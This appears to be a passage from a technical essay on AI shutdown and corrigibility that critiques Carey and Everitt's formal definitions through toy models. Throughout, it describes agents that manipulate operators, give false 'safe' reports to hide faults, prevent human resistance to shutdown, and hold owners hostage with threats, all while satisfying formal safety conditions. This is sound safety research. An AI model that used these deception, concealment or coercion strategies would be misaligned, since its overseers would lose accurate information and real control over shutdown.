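Taylor's other problem, "preventing resistance", bears more directly on the shutdown request. If people press the button and it fails, they may try to stop the agent by other means, such as bombs, which would interfere with U_a. Since the agent gives weight to cases in which the button fails, it has a reason to prevent this resistance, and Taylor suggests that it might do so by manipulating people psychologically. She thinks that telling people not to resist if the button fails would be a brittle and unrealistic solution.

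For example, suppose the agent gets a utility of 10 from its task, and there is a 30% chance that people will want to shut it down. If the button failed, they would find another way to do it, which would reduce the agent's utility by 5. Reassuring them in advance that all is well would reduce it by 1. In the imagined case do(H = 1), the agent expects 10 − 0.3 × 5 = 8.5 if it leaves people alone and 10 − 1 = 9 if it reassures them, so it reassures them. It does this to prepare for a button failure that almost never happens. But people who believe that all is well do not press a working button either, so the 30% chance of a shutdown request disappears.

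The intervention cuts the request off from its causes but leaves those causes in place, including the wish to stop the agent. The agent gains nothing by changing the request, but it can still gain by changing the wish, which affects its reward in ways that don't depend on the request. Taylor attributes both problems to the agent ignoring the cases in which the button works normally, which make up nearly all of the probability. She thinks a solution without causal counterfactuals would be better but is unsure whether one exists.

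### The general form

Carey and Everitt classify causal indifference as a special case of the path-specific objectives of Farquhar and colleagues, with the request as the protected variable. An imagined request h takes the place of the real one, and the agent maximises

P′(H = 1) E[R | do(H = 1)] + P′(H = 0) E[R | do(H = 0)],

where P′ is a set of weights that does not depend on what the agent does, and R is whichever reward applies to the request. Causal indifference gives weight to both requests. Carey and Everitt describe utility indifference as using H = 1 alone, although it conditions on that request and does not impose it. Farquhar and colleagues would instead take the request that would have followed from some default action.

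A designer can also protect more than one variable. To deal with Taylor's resistance problem, for instance, the designer could protect both the request and the human's wish to stop the agent. The agent would then ignore the benefit of reassuring people, so in the example above it would not give up 1 unit of utility to reassure them.

The weights affect how well the agent prepares for each request, and the protected variables affect which routes to its reward it ignores. Neither gives the agent credit for a well-informed request. An action that affects its reward only through the request, such as an honest or false report, therefore does not change its score.

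### Manipulation that leaves the score unchanged

The chatbot model makes the tie easy to see. Let R_task be 1 if the chatbot keeps running and 0 if it stops, and score its three policies by causal indifference:

| Policy | R_task under do(H = 1) | R_stop under do(H = 0) | Score | User's expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respect and obey | 1 | 0 | 1 | +1/2 |
| Manipulate and obey | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1/2 |
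| Manipulate and invert | 0 | −k | −k | +1/2 |

Causal indifference rules out the disobedient chatbot but ranks the two obedient ones equally, because an imposed request is the same whether or not the chatbot has manipulated anyone. Utility indifference also ranks them equally, because an obedient chatbot always runs when H = 1.

A small difference in R_task can break the tie. The chatbot manipulates its users if manipulative conversation takes slightly less computing time, adding 0.01 to R_task, and doesn't if honest conversation has that advantage instead. This difference has nothing to do with shutdown, but it changes the average user's utility by a whole unit.

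### Manipulation that brings a bonus

In Carey and Everitt's Example 25, an agent gets a bonus for manipulating a human operator. The operator prefers either shutdown (L = 0) or continued operation (L = 1), with equal probability. The agent may manipulate the operator (D1 = 1) or not (D1 = 0). A fair coin ε determines whether manipulation works, and when it does, an operator who prefers shutdown does not request it. The system then follows the operator's request, so S = H.

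The printed formulas do not produce this behaviour, and Carey's thesis repeats them. Under the printed rule for H, an operator who prefers shutdown always requests it, with or without manipulation. The version below exchanges "and" and "or" in that rule and replaces 3L − 4 with 4L − 3 in the utility:

H = L OR (D1 AND ε)

U = S(4L − 3)

These changes reproduce the behaviour Carey and Everitt describe and their reported average utility of −1/4, but the worst outcome becomes −3 instead of the −4 in their text.

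| Operator | Probability | Request and utility without manipulation | Request and utility with manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers running on | 1/2 | H = 1, U = +1 | H = 1, U = +1 |
| Prefers shutdown, manipulation would fail | 1/4 | H = 0, U = 0 | H = 0, U = 0 |
| Prefers shutdown, manipulation would work | 1/4 | H = 0, U = 0 | H = 1, U = −3 |
| Expected utility | | +1/2 | −1/4 |

While it runs, the agent earns 1, plus a bonus γ if it has manipulated the operator. Under utility indifference, it expects 1 + γ if it manipulates and 1 if it doesn't. The scores under causal indifference are the same, because the system stops under do(H = 0) whatever the agent did earlier. (Carey and Everitt's total has an extra constant, β, which does not affect the choice.) Both agents therefore manipulate the operator for any positive γ. The operator then lapses in vigilance a quarter of the time and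 would have done better, on average, to shut the system down at once.

Carey and Everitt do not specify where γ comes from, but it could come from many ordinary tasks. The warehouse agent that shortens its reports to save computing time earns such a bonus, and an assistant would earn one if its users rated flattering answers more highly. No penalty for disobedience would help, because the agent never disobeys.

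In this example, indifference does protect the operator when manipulation carries a small penalty, but not when it carries no penalty or earns a reward. An ordinary agent that seeks the same reward also values the extra running time. Manipulation raises its chance of running from 1/2 to 3/4, so it expects 3/4 + γ with manipulation and 1/2 without. It will therefore manipulate despite any penalty smaller than 1/4, whereas an indifferent agent will not manipulate if there is any penalty.

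### What the guarantees assume

Despite such examples, Carey and Everitt prove that both algorithms can produce agents with the properties they want. Their Proposition 16 covers utility indifference and Proposition 17 causal indifference. Each shows that a suitable penalty k exists if certain conditions hold:

| | Utility indifference (Proposition 16) | Causal indifference (Proposition 17) |
|---|---|---|
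| Vigilance | Every policy whose first part maximises E[R_task \| H = 1] ensures vigilance | For all large enough k, policies with the highest score ensure vigilance |
| Obedience | After any such first part, the agent can still obey the requests that occur | Some obedient policy exists |
| Caution | Every policy is cautious | For all large enough k, policies with the highest score are cautious |
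| Requests | Both requests have positive probability under every policy | No condition |
| Result | A weakly shutdown instructable policy | A shutdown instructable policy |

Causal indifference achieves a stronger form of obedience than utility indifference, under weaker conditions. Its obedience condition requires only that the agent could have acted in some way that kept shutdown possible. Utility indifference requires that shutdown remain possible whatever the agent does at D1, because the agent will not ensure this itself. The warehouse agent's unstoppable subagents violate this condition. Utility indifference also requires both requests to have some chance of occurring, because it conditions on them, and one cannot condition on an event that never happens. Causal indifference imposes the request instead, which is possible even if the request never happens, so it achieves full obedience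 while utility indifference achieves only the weak form.

The proofs show that the agent obeys when the penalty for disobedience outweighs any task reward it could gain. For causal indifference, suppose that the agent's expected task reward always lies between −10 and 10, and that every disobedient policy keeps the system running after at least 2% of imposed shutdown requests. If k is greater than 20/0.02 = 1,000, disobedience lowers the expected score by more than 20. A disobedient policy then scores below 10 − 20 = −10, while an obedient one scores at least −10, so the agent obeys. The models have finitely many policies, so there is always a smallest rate of disobedience among the disobedient ones from which to calculate k.

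The proofs assume vigilance rather than derive it. Their first condition says that the human is vigilant under any policy an indifferent agent would choose. Carey and Everitt call this a "bridging assumption" and write that causal indifference does not give the agent an incentive to inform the human properly. Propositions 16 and 17 therefore show that indifferent agents obey under suitable conditions, but they cannot support the claim that indifference makes people vigilant.

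The assumption is hard to satisfy. It fails in Example 25 whenever γ is positive. It also fails for the chatbot, where a tie is enough, because if an honest policy and a manipulative one share the highest score, some highest-scoring policy does not ensure vigilance. The assumption holds only if every policy that leads to a lapse scores strictly less than some other policy, for reasons unrelated to the request.

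If γ is negative in Example 25, both propositions apply, because the operator already knows their own preference and the agent only has to leave them alone. Carey and Everitt accordingly mention indifference among the methods that could discourage lying. In the hidden-fault example, however, leaving the human alone is not enough, because the human knows about the fault only if the agent reports it. If an accurate report takes any more effort than a bare "safe", an agent with no stake in the request has a reason not to write one.

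### Later designs

More recent proposals achieve indifference by other means. Thornley, whose statement of the shutdown problem Thorstad revises, proposes agents with incomplete preferences. Such an agent prefers one possible future to another only if it runs for the same length of time in both. It has no preference between a longer run and a shorter one, so it has no reason to give up anything to delay or hasten shutdown. But it still compares runs of equal length, so the problem in Example 25 can still arise. If manipulating the operator brought a bonus in both short and long runs, the agent would do better by manipulating whatever the length of the run, and its lack of preference between lengths would not prevent this.

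*Corrigibility Transformation* covers corrections to an agent's goals as well as shutdown. It proposes giving an agent that accepts a correction the reward it predicted it would get if it could prevent the correction without penalty, so the agent loses nothing by accepting. But by itself, this rule gives the agent no incentive to point out that it needs correcting, because its reward is the same whether or not its overseers find out.

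## Whether human control requires a vigilant human

An agent that plans as if it could not influence the shutdown request has no dependable reason to keep the human informed. This matters only if people have to be vigilant to stay in control, which is not obvious. Someone with a working off switch seems to be in control of a machine whether or not they use the switch wisely.

Carey and Everitt give two arguments for requiring vigilance. They prove that an obedient and cautious agent does a vigilant human no harm on average, and the proof fails if the human is not vigilant. They also prove that whenever vigilance can lapse, under some preferences the human would do better to shut the agent down.

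### Why the three conditions guarantee that the human benefits

The proof sorts the situations the human may face by what the human knows when deciding on the request. As before, i stands for that information. Call i a danger case if running on is worse for the human, in expectation, than shutdown:

E[U | i] < E[U | i, do(S = 0)].

The proof then takes five steps:

1. In every danger case the human requests shutdown, by vigilance.
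2. The system therefore shuts down in every danger case, by obedience, and the human gets exactly what shutdown gives.
3. In every other case the human can expect at least what shutdown would give, because otherwise it would be a danger case.
4. Averaging over all cases gives E[U] ≥ E[U | do(S = 0)].
5. The right-hand side is at least 0, by caution, so E[U] ≥ 0.

The averaging in step 4 depends on the human deciding before the system is shut down. The shutdown does not change what the human knew when deciding, so each case has the same probability on both sides.

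When the reports in the hidden-fault example are honest, a human who hears "safe" does better than under immediate shutdown, and a human who hears "danger" does equally well. The average of 0.95 is therefore higher than the 0 from immediate shutdown.

Strictly speaking, there are no danger cases when the agent is obedient and the human is vigilant. The expected outcomes of letting the system run and of shutting it down both assume the policy the agent actually follows, so they are equal once the system is certain to stop. The proof therefore shows that the human can expect to do at least as well as they would from shutdown, not just on average but given whatever they know at the time of the decision.

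The proof assumes obedience only to requests that the human actually makes, so a weakly shutdown instructable policy is also beneficial. The case for full obedience therefore requires a different argument.

### Removing one condition at a time

Harm can occur if any one of the three conditions is missing, even when the other two hold. The first two rows below come from the chatbot's formulas, and the third is a separate illustration.

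| Missing condition | Policy | What happens | Expected U |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vigilance | Manipulate and obey (M = 1, O = H) | Users ask for the wrong thing and get it | −1/2 |
| Obedience | Respect and invert (M = 0, O = 1 − H) | Users ask for the right thing and get the opposite | −1/2 |
| Caution | Obey, but make shutdown very costly | The human sensibly lets the agent run | −3 |

"Respect and invert" describes an honest chatbot that does the opposite of what its users ask. When the conversation is bad for users, they ask it to stop, but it keeps talking and they get a utility of −1. When the conversation is good for them, they ask it to continue, but it stops and they get 0. The users are vigilant and shutdown would not harm them, so obedience is the only condition that fails.

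For the third row, suppose an agent reorganises a factory so badly that the owner loses 3 while the agent runs but would lose 5 if it stopped. A vigilant owner therefore never requests shutdown, like the users whose diaries the chatbot took over.

These cases show that the guarantee needs all three conditions, but not that a human who lapses must end up worse off than under shutdown. Suppose that in the hidden-fault example the agent reports the fault, but in such soothing language that the human lets the system run anyway. This counts as a lapse because the report contains everything the human needs to know, and it happens in 5% of cases. The human's expected utility is 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 10 = 0.45. That is less than the 0.95 they could have had but better than shutdown, so someone who wanted only a positive average could tolerate the lapse.

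### When the human changes their mind

People usually expect an off switch to work for them even if they come to want something else, which is more than expecting it to have a positive outcome on average. Alexander Turner, an AI safety researcher, called a property of this kind "non-obstruction" in 2020 and suggested that it is an underlying reason for wanting corrigible agents. Michael Dennis suggested in a comment that corrigibility might be the only way to achieve it. Carey and Everitt set out to test both ideas formally.

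They represent a change of mind by replacing two rules in the causal model. One is the rule for the human's utility U, and the other is the rule for the request H, since people who want different things will usually ask for different things. The agent's policy stays the same. A policy is non-obstructive for a given set of such changes if, after each of them,

E[U] ≥ E[U | do(S = 0)].

In other words, the human does at least as well with the agent as they would if it shut down. (The 2023 paper prints > in this formula, and Carey has ≥ in his thesis. The correction matters, because with a strict inequality an agent that always shut down would count as obstructing everyone.)

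Only an agent that never runs could pass this test for every conceivable change. For any other agent, one can imagine a human who comes to hate it running but keeps making the same requests. Suppose the values of users reverse, so that U = S(1 − 2L), but they still ask the chatbot that respects and obeys them for what they used to want. The users who ask to continue now lose 1, and the average falls from +1/2 to −1/2. If their requests reverse along with their values, the average returns to +1/2. The chatbot behaves the same way in both cases, and the loss comes from users who no longer ask for what is good for them.

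Carey and Everitt therefore consider only changes that preserve vigilance, meaning that the human remains vigilant in every circumstance in which they were vigilant before. By their Theorem 14, obedient policies that ensure vigilance are non-obstructive for every such change, and any other policy obstructs the human under at least one.

### Why obedience and vigilance prevent obstruction

This direction of the theorem reuses the benefit proof. Suppose a policy is obedient and ensures vigilance, and change the human's utility and behaviour in a way that preserves vigilance. It remains to check that the agent is still obedient.

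Obedience concerns what the agent does when someone imposes the request H = 0. Neither the new utility function nor the human's new behaviour affects this, because U comes after S in the causal chain and an imposed request overrides whatever rule the human follows. The agent therefore remains obedient, and by steps 1 to 4 of the benefit proof, the human does at least as well as under shutdown.

Full obedience is essential here because a human who changes their mind may make new requests, and the weak form does not constrain how the agent responds to them.

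### Why a lapse leads to obstruction

For the other direction, Carey and Everitt show that if a policy fails either condition, they can construct a human whom it obstructs.

Suppose first that vigilance can lapse. There is then some danger case in which the human may not request shutdown. The system must also have some chance of running on in that case, since otherwise the human would lose nothing compared with shutdown. Carey and Everitt leave the human's behaviour alone and write a new utility function that punishes the failure to stop:

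U_new = −α if i is a danger case and S ≠ 0, and U_new = U otherwise.

The penalty α is larger than any loss possible under the old utility function. Because U comes last in the chain, changing it does not affect what the human knows or requests, or when the system shuts down. The lapses also occur in the same cases, because continuing to run is now worse in the danger cases and unchanged elsewhere. The new preferences therefore preserve vigilance. As α grows, the human's expected utility falls without limit, but the value of shutdown stays the same because the penalty never applies after shutdown, so for a large enough α the human would do better to shut the agent down.

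In the soothing report example, the danger case is that the human reads about the fault and lets the system run, which has a probability of 0.05. If running with the fault carries a penalty of α, the human's expected utility is 0.95 − 0.05α. This is 0.45 when α is 10 and −4.05 when α is 100. When α is 19, it is 0, the same as for shutdown.

Now suppose that the human is vigilant but the system is disobedient. Then there must be some information i′ with which an imposed request for shutdown could fail. Carey and Everitt change the human's behaviour and utility so that the human requests shutdown whenever they have i′, and loses α whenever the system ignores a request. An extra request for shutdown is never a lapse, so the human is still vigilant. But the system now sometimes ignores a real request, and a large enough α again makes shutdown the better option.

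This construction applies to the chatbot that benefits every user but would ignore a request to stop. Its policy is weakly shutdown instructable and has a value of +1, because nobody ever asks it to stop. If its users began to ask, and minded being ignored, each would get −α instead of the 0 they would get from shutdown.

### How much the theorem proves

Carey and Everitt conclude that anything weaker than obedience and vigilance would not guarantee that the human is in proper control. But the theorem shows only that a lapse does harm under some possible preferences, which need not be those of the person who uses the agent. The human who receives soothing reports is obstructed only if running with the fault lowers their utility by more than 19.

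How much this weakens the argument depends on how well the designer knows what the human wants. A designer who was certain that the harm from the fault could never exceed 10 could accept an occasional lapse, but designers can rarely be that certain. The proof also doesn't rely on bizarre preferences, since in the case of a lapse the human only has to care more than expected about a harm they had enough information to avoid.

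Non-obstruction is also weaker than shutdown instructability, because it does not require caution. The agent that reorganised the factory passes the test, since −3 is better than −5. Carey and Everitt therefore say that the theorem only partly confirms Dennis's conjecture. The test compares the agent's outcome with the outcome of shutting it down after it has acted at D1. Turner's original comparison was with never having switched the agent on, and an agent that had made itself indispensable would fail that test.

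The restriction to changes that preserve vigilance leaves a more serious gap. Carey and Everitt introduce the restriction partly because people may pay less attention after their preferences change, but it also excludes some changes that leave people just as attentive. Suppose the human in the hidden-fault example does not mind the fault, so running is worth 1 with or without it. The agent always reports "safe". The human never needs to request shutdown, so they are vigilant, and the agent would obey if they asked.

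Then the human comes to care about the fault, and running with it is now worth −30. The agent still reports "safe", and the human still lets the system run. Their expected utility is 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 30 = −0.55, so they should request shutdown, but they don't. An honest agent would have told them about the fault, giving them an expected utility of 0.95. The human was vigilant before the change in preferences but not after it, so the theorem, which covers only changes that preserve vigilance, does not apply. The concealing agent counts as non-obstructive, even though its concealment is why the human cannot act on their new preferences.

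So the theorem covers people who change their minds and can still make the right request, but it does not require the agent to preserve their ability to do this under preferences they do not yet have.

### An agent that stops without being asked

An agent could also benefit people by working out for itself when to stop. Carey and Everitt concede that shutdown instructability has a practical drawback here, because it requires constant supervision. They mention proposals for AI systems that would act on the overseer's values without waiting for instructions, and define a corresponding property called shutdown alignment. A policy is shutdown aligned if, for all information i that the human might have,

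E[U | i] < E[U | i, do(S = 0)] implies P(S = 0 | i) = 1.

The formula for shutdown alignment resembles the one for vigilance, but its conclusion is that the system shuts down rather than that the human asks it to. The proof of benefit works for any policy that is shutdown aligned and cautious, because shutdown alignment directly guarantees what steps 1 and 2 derived from vigilance and obedience. Every shutdown instructable policy is also shutdown aligned.

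"Manipulate and invert" is shutdown aligned because the chatbot stops for exactly those users who ought to leave, but it is not obedient. Users do as well as they would with the honest chatbot, even though every one of them has asked for the wrong thing. An agent can therefore benefit people who are not alert in the ordinary sense.

The formal definition nevertheless counts these users as vigilant, along with the users of any shutdown-aligned agent, however confused they may be. Users can lapse in vigilance only in a danger case, and a shutdown-aligned agent leaves no danger cases. Its policy may still lack obedience, but a shutdown-aligned agent that is also obedient and cautious is shutdown instructable.

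In many settings an aligned agent would have to obey anyway. Carey and Everitt's Theorem 10 says that a shutdown-aligned policy is at least weakly shutdown instructable if it meets four conditions:

- It does not shut down every time.
- The agent's decision at D2 settles whether shutdown occurs.
- The agent is uncertain about the human's values, so that whenever the human lapses or requests shutdown, shutdown may be the better option.
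- The policy is cautious.

A shutdown-aligned agent must stop when asked if it cannot rule out that the human is right, because continuing would risk doing what alignment forbids. The chatbot in "manipulate and invert" avoids this requirement because its manipulation reliably inverts users' requests. When a manipulated user asks to stop, the chatbot can be certain that the conversation is good for them. If the manipulation randomized the requests, they would give the chatbot no information, and it could be shutdown aligned only by stopping every time it was asked.

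(The printed formula for the uncertainty condition is stricter than this. As soon as there is any chance of a request, it requires that shutdown might be the better option whatever the agent observes. An aligned agent that met all four conditions would then never receive a shutdown request. Applying the condition to each observation separately avoids the problem and fits Carey and Everitt's own explanation of it.)

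An agent that relies on its own reading of the user also suffers when that reading is wrong. Suppose that the chatbot's manipulation fails with probability q and the chatbot cannot tell. When it fails, users ask for the right thing and get the opposite, which is worth −1/2 on average. The expected utility of "manipulate and invert" is then

(1 − q)(1/2) + q(−1/2) = 1/2 − q.

The policy does harm if manipulation fails more than half the time, and any failure keeps some users in a conversation they should have left. "Respect and obey" is worth 1/2 regardless of q.

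Even with perfect knowledge, shutdown alignment does not imply non-obstruction for vigilance-preserving changes in a user's values (Carey and Everitt, Proposition 15). Their example is a user who only wants to be obeyed. One way to write this is U = 1 if S = H and U = −1 otherwise, which reproduces the values they report. The users' behaviour does not change.

| Policy | Users care about the conversation | Users only want to be obeyed |
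|---|---|---|
| Respect and obey | +1/2 | +1 |
| Manipulate and obey | −1/2 | +1 |
| Manipulate and invert | +1/2 | −1 |
| Immediate shutdown | 0 | 0 |

A chatbot that always does the opposite of what people ask gives −1 to every user who wants to be obeyed. Immediate shutdown would average 0, because it would satisfy the half of them who ask for it. The aligned chatbot therefore obstructs these users, although it served them perfectly when they cared only about the conversation.

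In the second row of the table, the chatbot that manipulates users and then obeys them also gives +1 to those who only want to be obeyed, even though it has chosen their requests for them. So although Proposition 15 is a good argument for obedience, the argument for vigilance has to rest on the other construction, in which a lapse does the human great harm.

Carey and Everitt add that no other choice of permitted changes could favour shutdown alignment over shutdown instructability. Every shutdown instructable policy is also shutdown aligned, so if all shutdown aligned policies were non-obstructive for some other set of changes, all shutdown instructable policies would be too. This is correct, but it concerns only the strength of the guarantees and leaves out the burden of supervision, which was the reason for considering alignment.

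### Whether wise use of the button is the human's own job

One could accept that somebody must use the shutdown button wisely but deny that this is the agent's responsibility. A car's brakes aren't faulty just because the driver failed to use them. On this view, the agent must obey and not interfere with its supervisor, who is responsible for the rest.

Some work on corrigibility fits this division, without necessarily defending it. *Simplifying Corrigibility* recommends reducing the concept to a bare minimum and trying to solve that. It contrasts this with the approach of Max Harms, who wants corrigibility to be the sole objective of a potentially superintelligent AI and has catalogued the many properties this would involve. *Corrigibility Transformation* tests its method on simple navigation puzzles and on language models that write code. The systems accepted shutdown and changes to their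 goals, and still performed well when no changes came. These results show how an agent responds to correction, and an agent could do equally well whether its overseers' corrections were wise or foolish.

The objection is strongest when the agent has done everything one could reasonably ask. Suppose the agent in the hidden-fault example reports the fault in plain words, but its supervisor is asleep. The supervisor does not request shutdown, the system keeps running, and the human loses 10. By Carey and Everitt's definition, the agent's policy does not ensure vigilance, so it is not shutdown instructable. It seems unfair to blame the agent for this.

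They reply that shutdown instructability is a joint property of the agent and the human. The definition describes which combinations of agent and human are safe, without assigning blame, and an honest agent with a sleeping supervisor is not a safe combination. Similarly, an inspector can certify a car's brakes without knowing who will drive it, but the certificate does not guarantee a safe journey. The remedy may be to change the supervisor rather than the agent.

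The word "ensures" is a little misleading for the same reason. A policy ensures vigilance if the human is vigilant under it, even if the agent does nothing to bring this about. If a supervisor can see everything relevant and always acts on it, the agent meets the condition just by leaving them alone. In that case, responsibility is divided in the way proposed in the objection.

It works less well when the supervisor depends on the agent for information. In the earlier example, the human never hears about the harmful plan. The agent obeys and does not interfere, but the human still ends up with −2. Nothing the human can observe distinguishes the harmful plan from the safe one, so the human is not being careless.

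Non-interference is also harder to ensure than the objection assumes. *Unconditional corrigibility is dangerous* argues that an AI needs a detailed model of a person to follow their instructions well, and that this model would also let it influence that person. It adds that a superintelligent system would have its own preferences, which it could pursue more efficiently by shaping its instructions than by following bad ones. The claim about preferences is speculative, and an indifferent agent would have nothing to gain from the request itself. But such an agent may still mislead people as a side effect of its work, and a detailed model of people would let an AI influence them whatever its preferences are.

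Obedience is still worth solving as a separate problem. A tester can check it by imposing requests, without knowing who the eventual supervisor will be. Even a perfectly informed human would have no control over an agent that didn't obey. But the comparison with brakes holds only if the driver can see the road without the car's help, and the warehouse manager learns what is happening in the warehouse mainly from the agent's reports.

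## What vigilance leaves out of informed and uncoerced judgment

A manager who depends on an agent's reports can still be vigilant by Carey and Everitt's definition. They see the main danger of manipulation as a powerful agent using threats, deception, or withholding of information to avoid shutdown. They write that a cautious agent that ensures vigilance cannot influence the human in these ways.

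This claim is too strong. Vigilance averages over everything the human does not know, so it can hold despite deception as long as the expected outcome of running the agent is still good. Caution is also an average, so it can hold despite a threat on some occasions if shutdown leaves the human well enough off on others. Two numerical examples, not taken from Carey and Everitt, show how much deception and coercion these conditions allow.

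### Concealing a fault

In the hidden-fault example, the system has a dangerous fault with probability 0.05, and honest reports give the human an expected utility of 0.95. Suppose instead that the agent reports "safe" whether or not there is a fault, and that the human lets the system run. Because the report carries no information, the human expects a utility of 0.45 from letting the system run, the same as with no report, and 0 from shutdown. A vigilant human therefore need not request shutdown. The agent would stop if asked, and stopping would do no harm, so the policy is shutdown instructable. A policy of staying silent is also shutdown instructable if the human lets the system run when they hear nothing.

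But in one case out of twenty, the agent knows that continuing to run will leave the human worse off by 10, and the human would stop the system if they knew this too. The agent can avoid that shutdown by deceiving the human with a false report or by staying silent and withholding the information.

If a fault has probability p, an agent that always reports "safe" gives the human an expected value of (1 − p) − 10p = 1 − 11p, which is at least 0 when p is at most 1/11 (about 9%).

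| Probability of a fault | Expected utility with honest reports | Expected utility if the agent always reports "safe" and the human lets it run | Is the human vigilant in the second case? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.89 | Yes |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.45 | Yes |
| 1/11 | 0.91 | 0 | Yes |
| 0.15 | 0.85 | −0.65 | No |

At the threshold, concealment destroys the entire value of the system and still meets the definition. Above the threshold, a vigilant human who knew nothing else would have to stop the system every time, but the agent could still hide some faults by reporting others. If a fault is present half the time and the agent reports nine faults out of ten, the chance of a fault after a report of "safe" is 1/11, and the human may let the system run.

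The threshold also rises with the agent's usefulness. If running without a fault were worth 10 instead of 1, the agent could conceal a fault that was present half the time.

Vigilance does better when the agent conceals a decision, as with the harmful plan that the human never hears about, because the definition takes account of the agent's actual policy. But whether there is a fault is a matter of chance, so a hidden fault counts only in proportion to its probability. A plan that depends on chance is treated just as leniently. If the agent intends to cause a loss of 10 whenever it finds an opportunity, and it finds one 5% of the time, the human can again expect 0.45.

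### Judging vigilance by what the agent knows

A stricter condition would take account of the agent's information as well as the human's. Let o be what the agent has observed by the time the human decides. One could then require that, for every i and o that can occur together,

E[U | i, o] < E[U | i, o, do(S = 0)] implies H = 0.

We call this informed vigilance. When there is a fault, continuing to run is worth −10 and shutting down is worth 0, so informed vigilance requires the human to request shutdown. Silence and false reports therefore fail this condition however rare the fault is, while honest reports satisfy it. If the agent is also obedient, the benefit proof applies separately to each combination of i and o, so the human can expect to do at least as well as under shutdown in every situation the agent can recognise.

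Informed vigilance still requires only that the human request shutdown when it is necessary, not that the human understand why. The agent passes whether it explains the fault or only says "danger". It also passes if it says "danger" every day, because the human then stops the system every day and never misses a necessary shutdown. But the human gets 0 instead of 0.95. Ordinary vigilance also allows these false alarms.

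If detecting the fault requires a diagnostic test, the agent could also skip the test and have nothing to report. The human's expected utility would return to 0.45 without any breach of informed vigilance. To prevent this, the condition would have to cover whatever the agent could have discovered with reasonable effort, and someone would have to decide how much effort is reasonable.

### A human held hostage

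Threats raise a different problem, because a person who gives in to one may be judging the situation correctly. Suppose a firm's owner loses 4 if an agent keeps running, and the agent threatens to destroy the firm's records if the owner shuts it down. If the agent is bluffing and shutdown would reduce the loss to 0, an owner who gives in fails to be vigilant. But if the agent would carry out the threat and the owner would lose 5, letting it run is the better choice.

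*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes coercion from manipulation on the ground that coercion leaves its victims' ability to make decisions intact. Coercion reduces their acceptable options to one and relies on them to choose it rationally. A test of whether people decide well will therefore not detect coercion, so Carey and Everitt have to rely on caution instead.

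Caution does exclude an agent that always takes its owner hostage, since shutdown would then be worth −5 on average. But suppose the agent does so only half the time, and the owner can see which state they are in:

| State | Probability | Utility if the agent shuts down | Utility if it runs on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1/2 | +6 | +6 |
| Hostage | 1/2 | −5 | −4 |
| Expected utility | | +0.5 | +1 |

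In the ordinary state, the agent has already done valuable work that will survive its shutdown, so shutdown is worth +0.5 on average and the agent is cautious. The owner is vigilant because they never have reason to request shutdown, and the agent would obey a request if they made one. The policy is shutdown instructable, although half the time the owner loses 4 and would lose more by objecting.

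The benefits in the ordinary state don't depend on the threats. If the agent did the same good work and left the owner at 0 in the other state, the owner would gain 3 on average instead of 1. The owner might still have accepted the original odds in advance, and Carey and Everitt do use expected utility throughout and assume that U already reflects any aversion to risk. But a shutdown button is supposed to give people a way out at the time, as well as a favourable bet beforehand.

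A conditional version of caution would require

E[U | i, do(S = 0)] ≥ 0

for every i that can occur. The hostage state fails because shutdown is worth −5 there. Threats in general would find it harder to escape this condition, because a threat works only if the human knows about it, which makes it part of i. The benefit proof also becomes stronger. With obedience and vigilance, E[U | i] is at least E[U | i, do(S = 0)], so it is at least 0 for every i, and the human can never recognise their situation as worse than neutral.

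This would also rule out some helpful agents. Suppose the second state is a flood that would have cost the owner 5 without the agent, and the agent's pumps reduce the loss to 4. The numbers are the same as before, but the agent is now rescuing the owner. The condition could instead replace 0 with what the owner would have had in the same circumstances without the agent. In the flood, that is −5, so the rescuer passes. In the original example it is still 0, so the hostage-taker fails.

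This comparison can be hard to make. Carroll and colleagues discuss a similar definition of harm, under which an action harms people if they would have been better off without it. They point out that for a system that recommends posts, "without it" could mean random posts, a competitor's system or no platform at all. The same difficulty arises for an agent that has run a firm for years, because the people who used to do its work may have left.

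### Manipulation that Carey and Everitt allow

Carey and Everitt concede that their definition allows other kinds of manipulation. The agent may influence the human's mood, their preferences, or their instructions about matters other than shutdown. It must still do enough good to be worth running, but this may not restrict it much, because a large benefit could compensate for a great deal of manipulation. In their example, an agent cures cancer while manipulating a human into giving it more computing power.

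Influence over preferences is a particular problem for the definition, which uses those preferences to measure how well the human does. Suppose the chatbot whose users benefit if L = 1 and suffer if L = 0 can change L. If it uses the first conversation to make everyone fond of it, then L = 1 for all users and nobody wants to leave. The formula then gives every user +1, compared with an average of +1/2 for the chatbot that respects and obeys them. By their original preferences, however, half of the users lose 1 and the average is 0. Whether the chatbot counts as helping its users therefore depends on which preferences the modeller uses to define U.

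A ban on all influence over people's attitudes would be too broad. Carroll and colleagues mention systems that order mathematics exercises, and these systems are useful only if they change what students believe. They suggest asking people beforehand what they would want, such as how much time they would like to spend on Facebook next month, and asking afterwards whether they approve of the change. Asking beforehand would help with the chatbot, since users would answer before it had changed them. Their later approval would be weaker evidence, because the chatbot might have produced it.

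Carey and Everitt also accept that an agent might manipulate a human into being vigilant. Suppose the supervisor in the hidden-fault example ignores dry technical reports. An agent that describes the fault accurately does not meet the definition, because the supervisor lets the system run and so is not vigilant. If the agent instead invents a story about deaths at a similar site, and the frightened supervisor stops the system, it does meet the definition.

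### Manipulation and valid consent

Most philosophers would say that the second agent manipulates the supervisor, even though the supervisor makes the right request. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, last revised in 2026) divides accounts of manipulation into three rough groups. Some philosophers think that manipulation bypasses or undermines people's reasoning, others that it tricks people into adopting faulty beliefs, emotions or reasons, and others that it is pressure that falls short of coercion, such as nagging or emotional blackmail.

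None of these accounts requires the target to end up worse off. Few philosophers, if any, hold that manipulation is wrong only when it does harm, because it seems possible to wrong people by manipulating them for their own good. In the entry's example, a man manipulates a friend into keeping her resolution to leave an abusive partner. He may be justified on balance, but helping her some other way would have been better. Massimo Renzo thinks manipulation can lead people to do what they have good reason to do, but for the wrong reason, and his account applies directly to the frightened supervisor.

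These accounts matter for shutdown because a decision to let an agent run is a kind of consent. Medical ethicists commonly hold that consent obtained by manipulation is not valid. If a surgeon conceals a 5% risk of serious harm because the operation is worthwhile on average, the patient may well benefit, but they have not given informed consent. The agent that always reports "safe" is similar, since vigilance ensures that the human has accepted a good bet but not that they knew what they were accepting.

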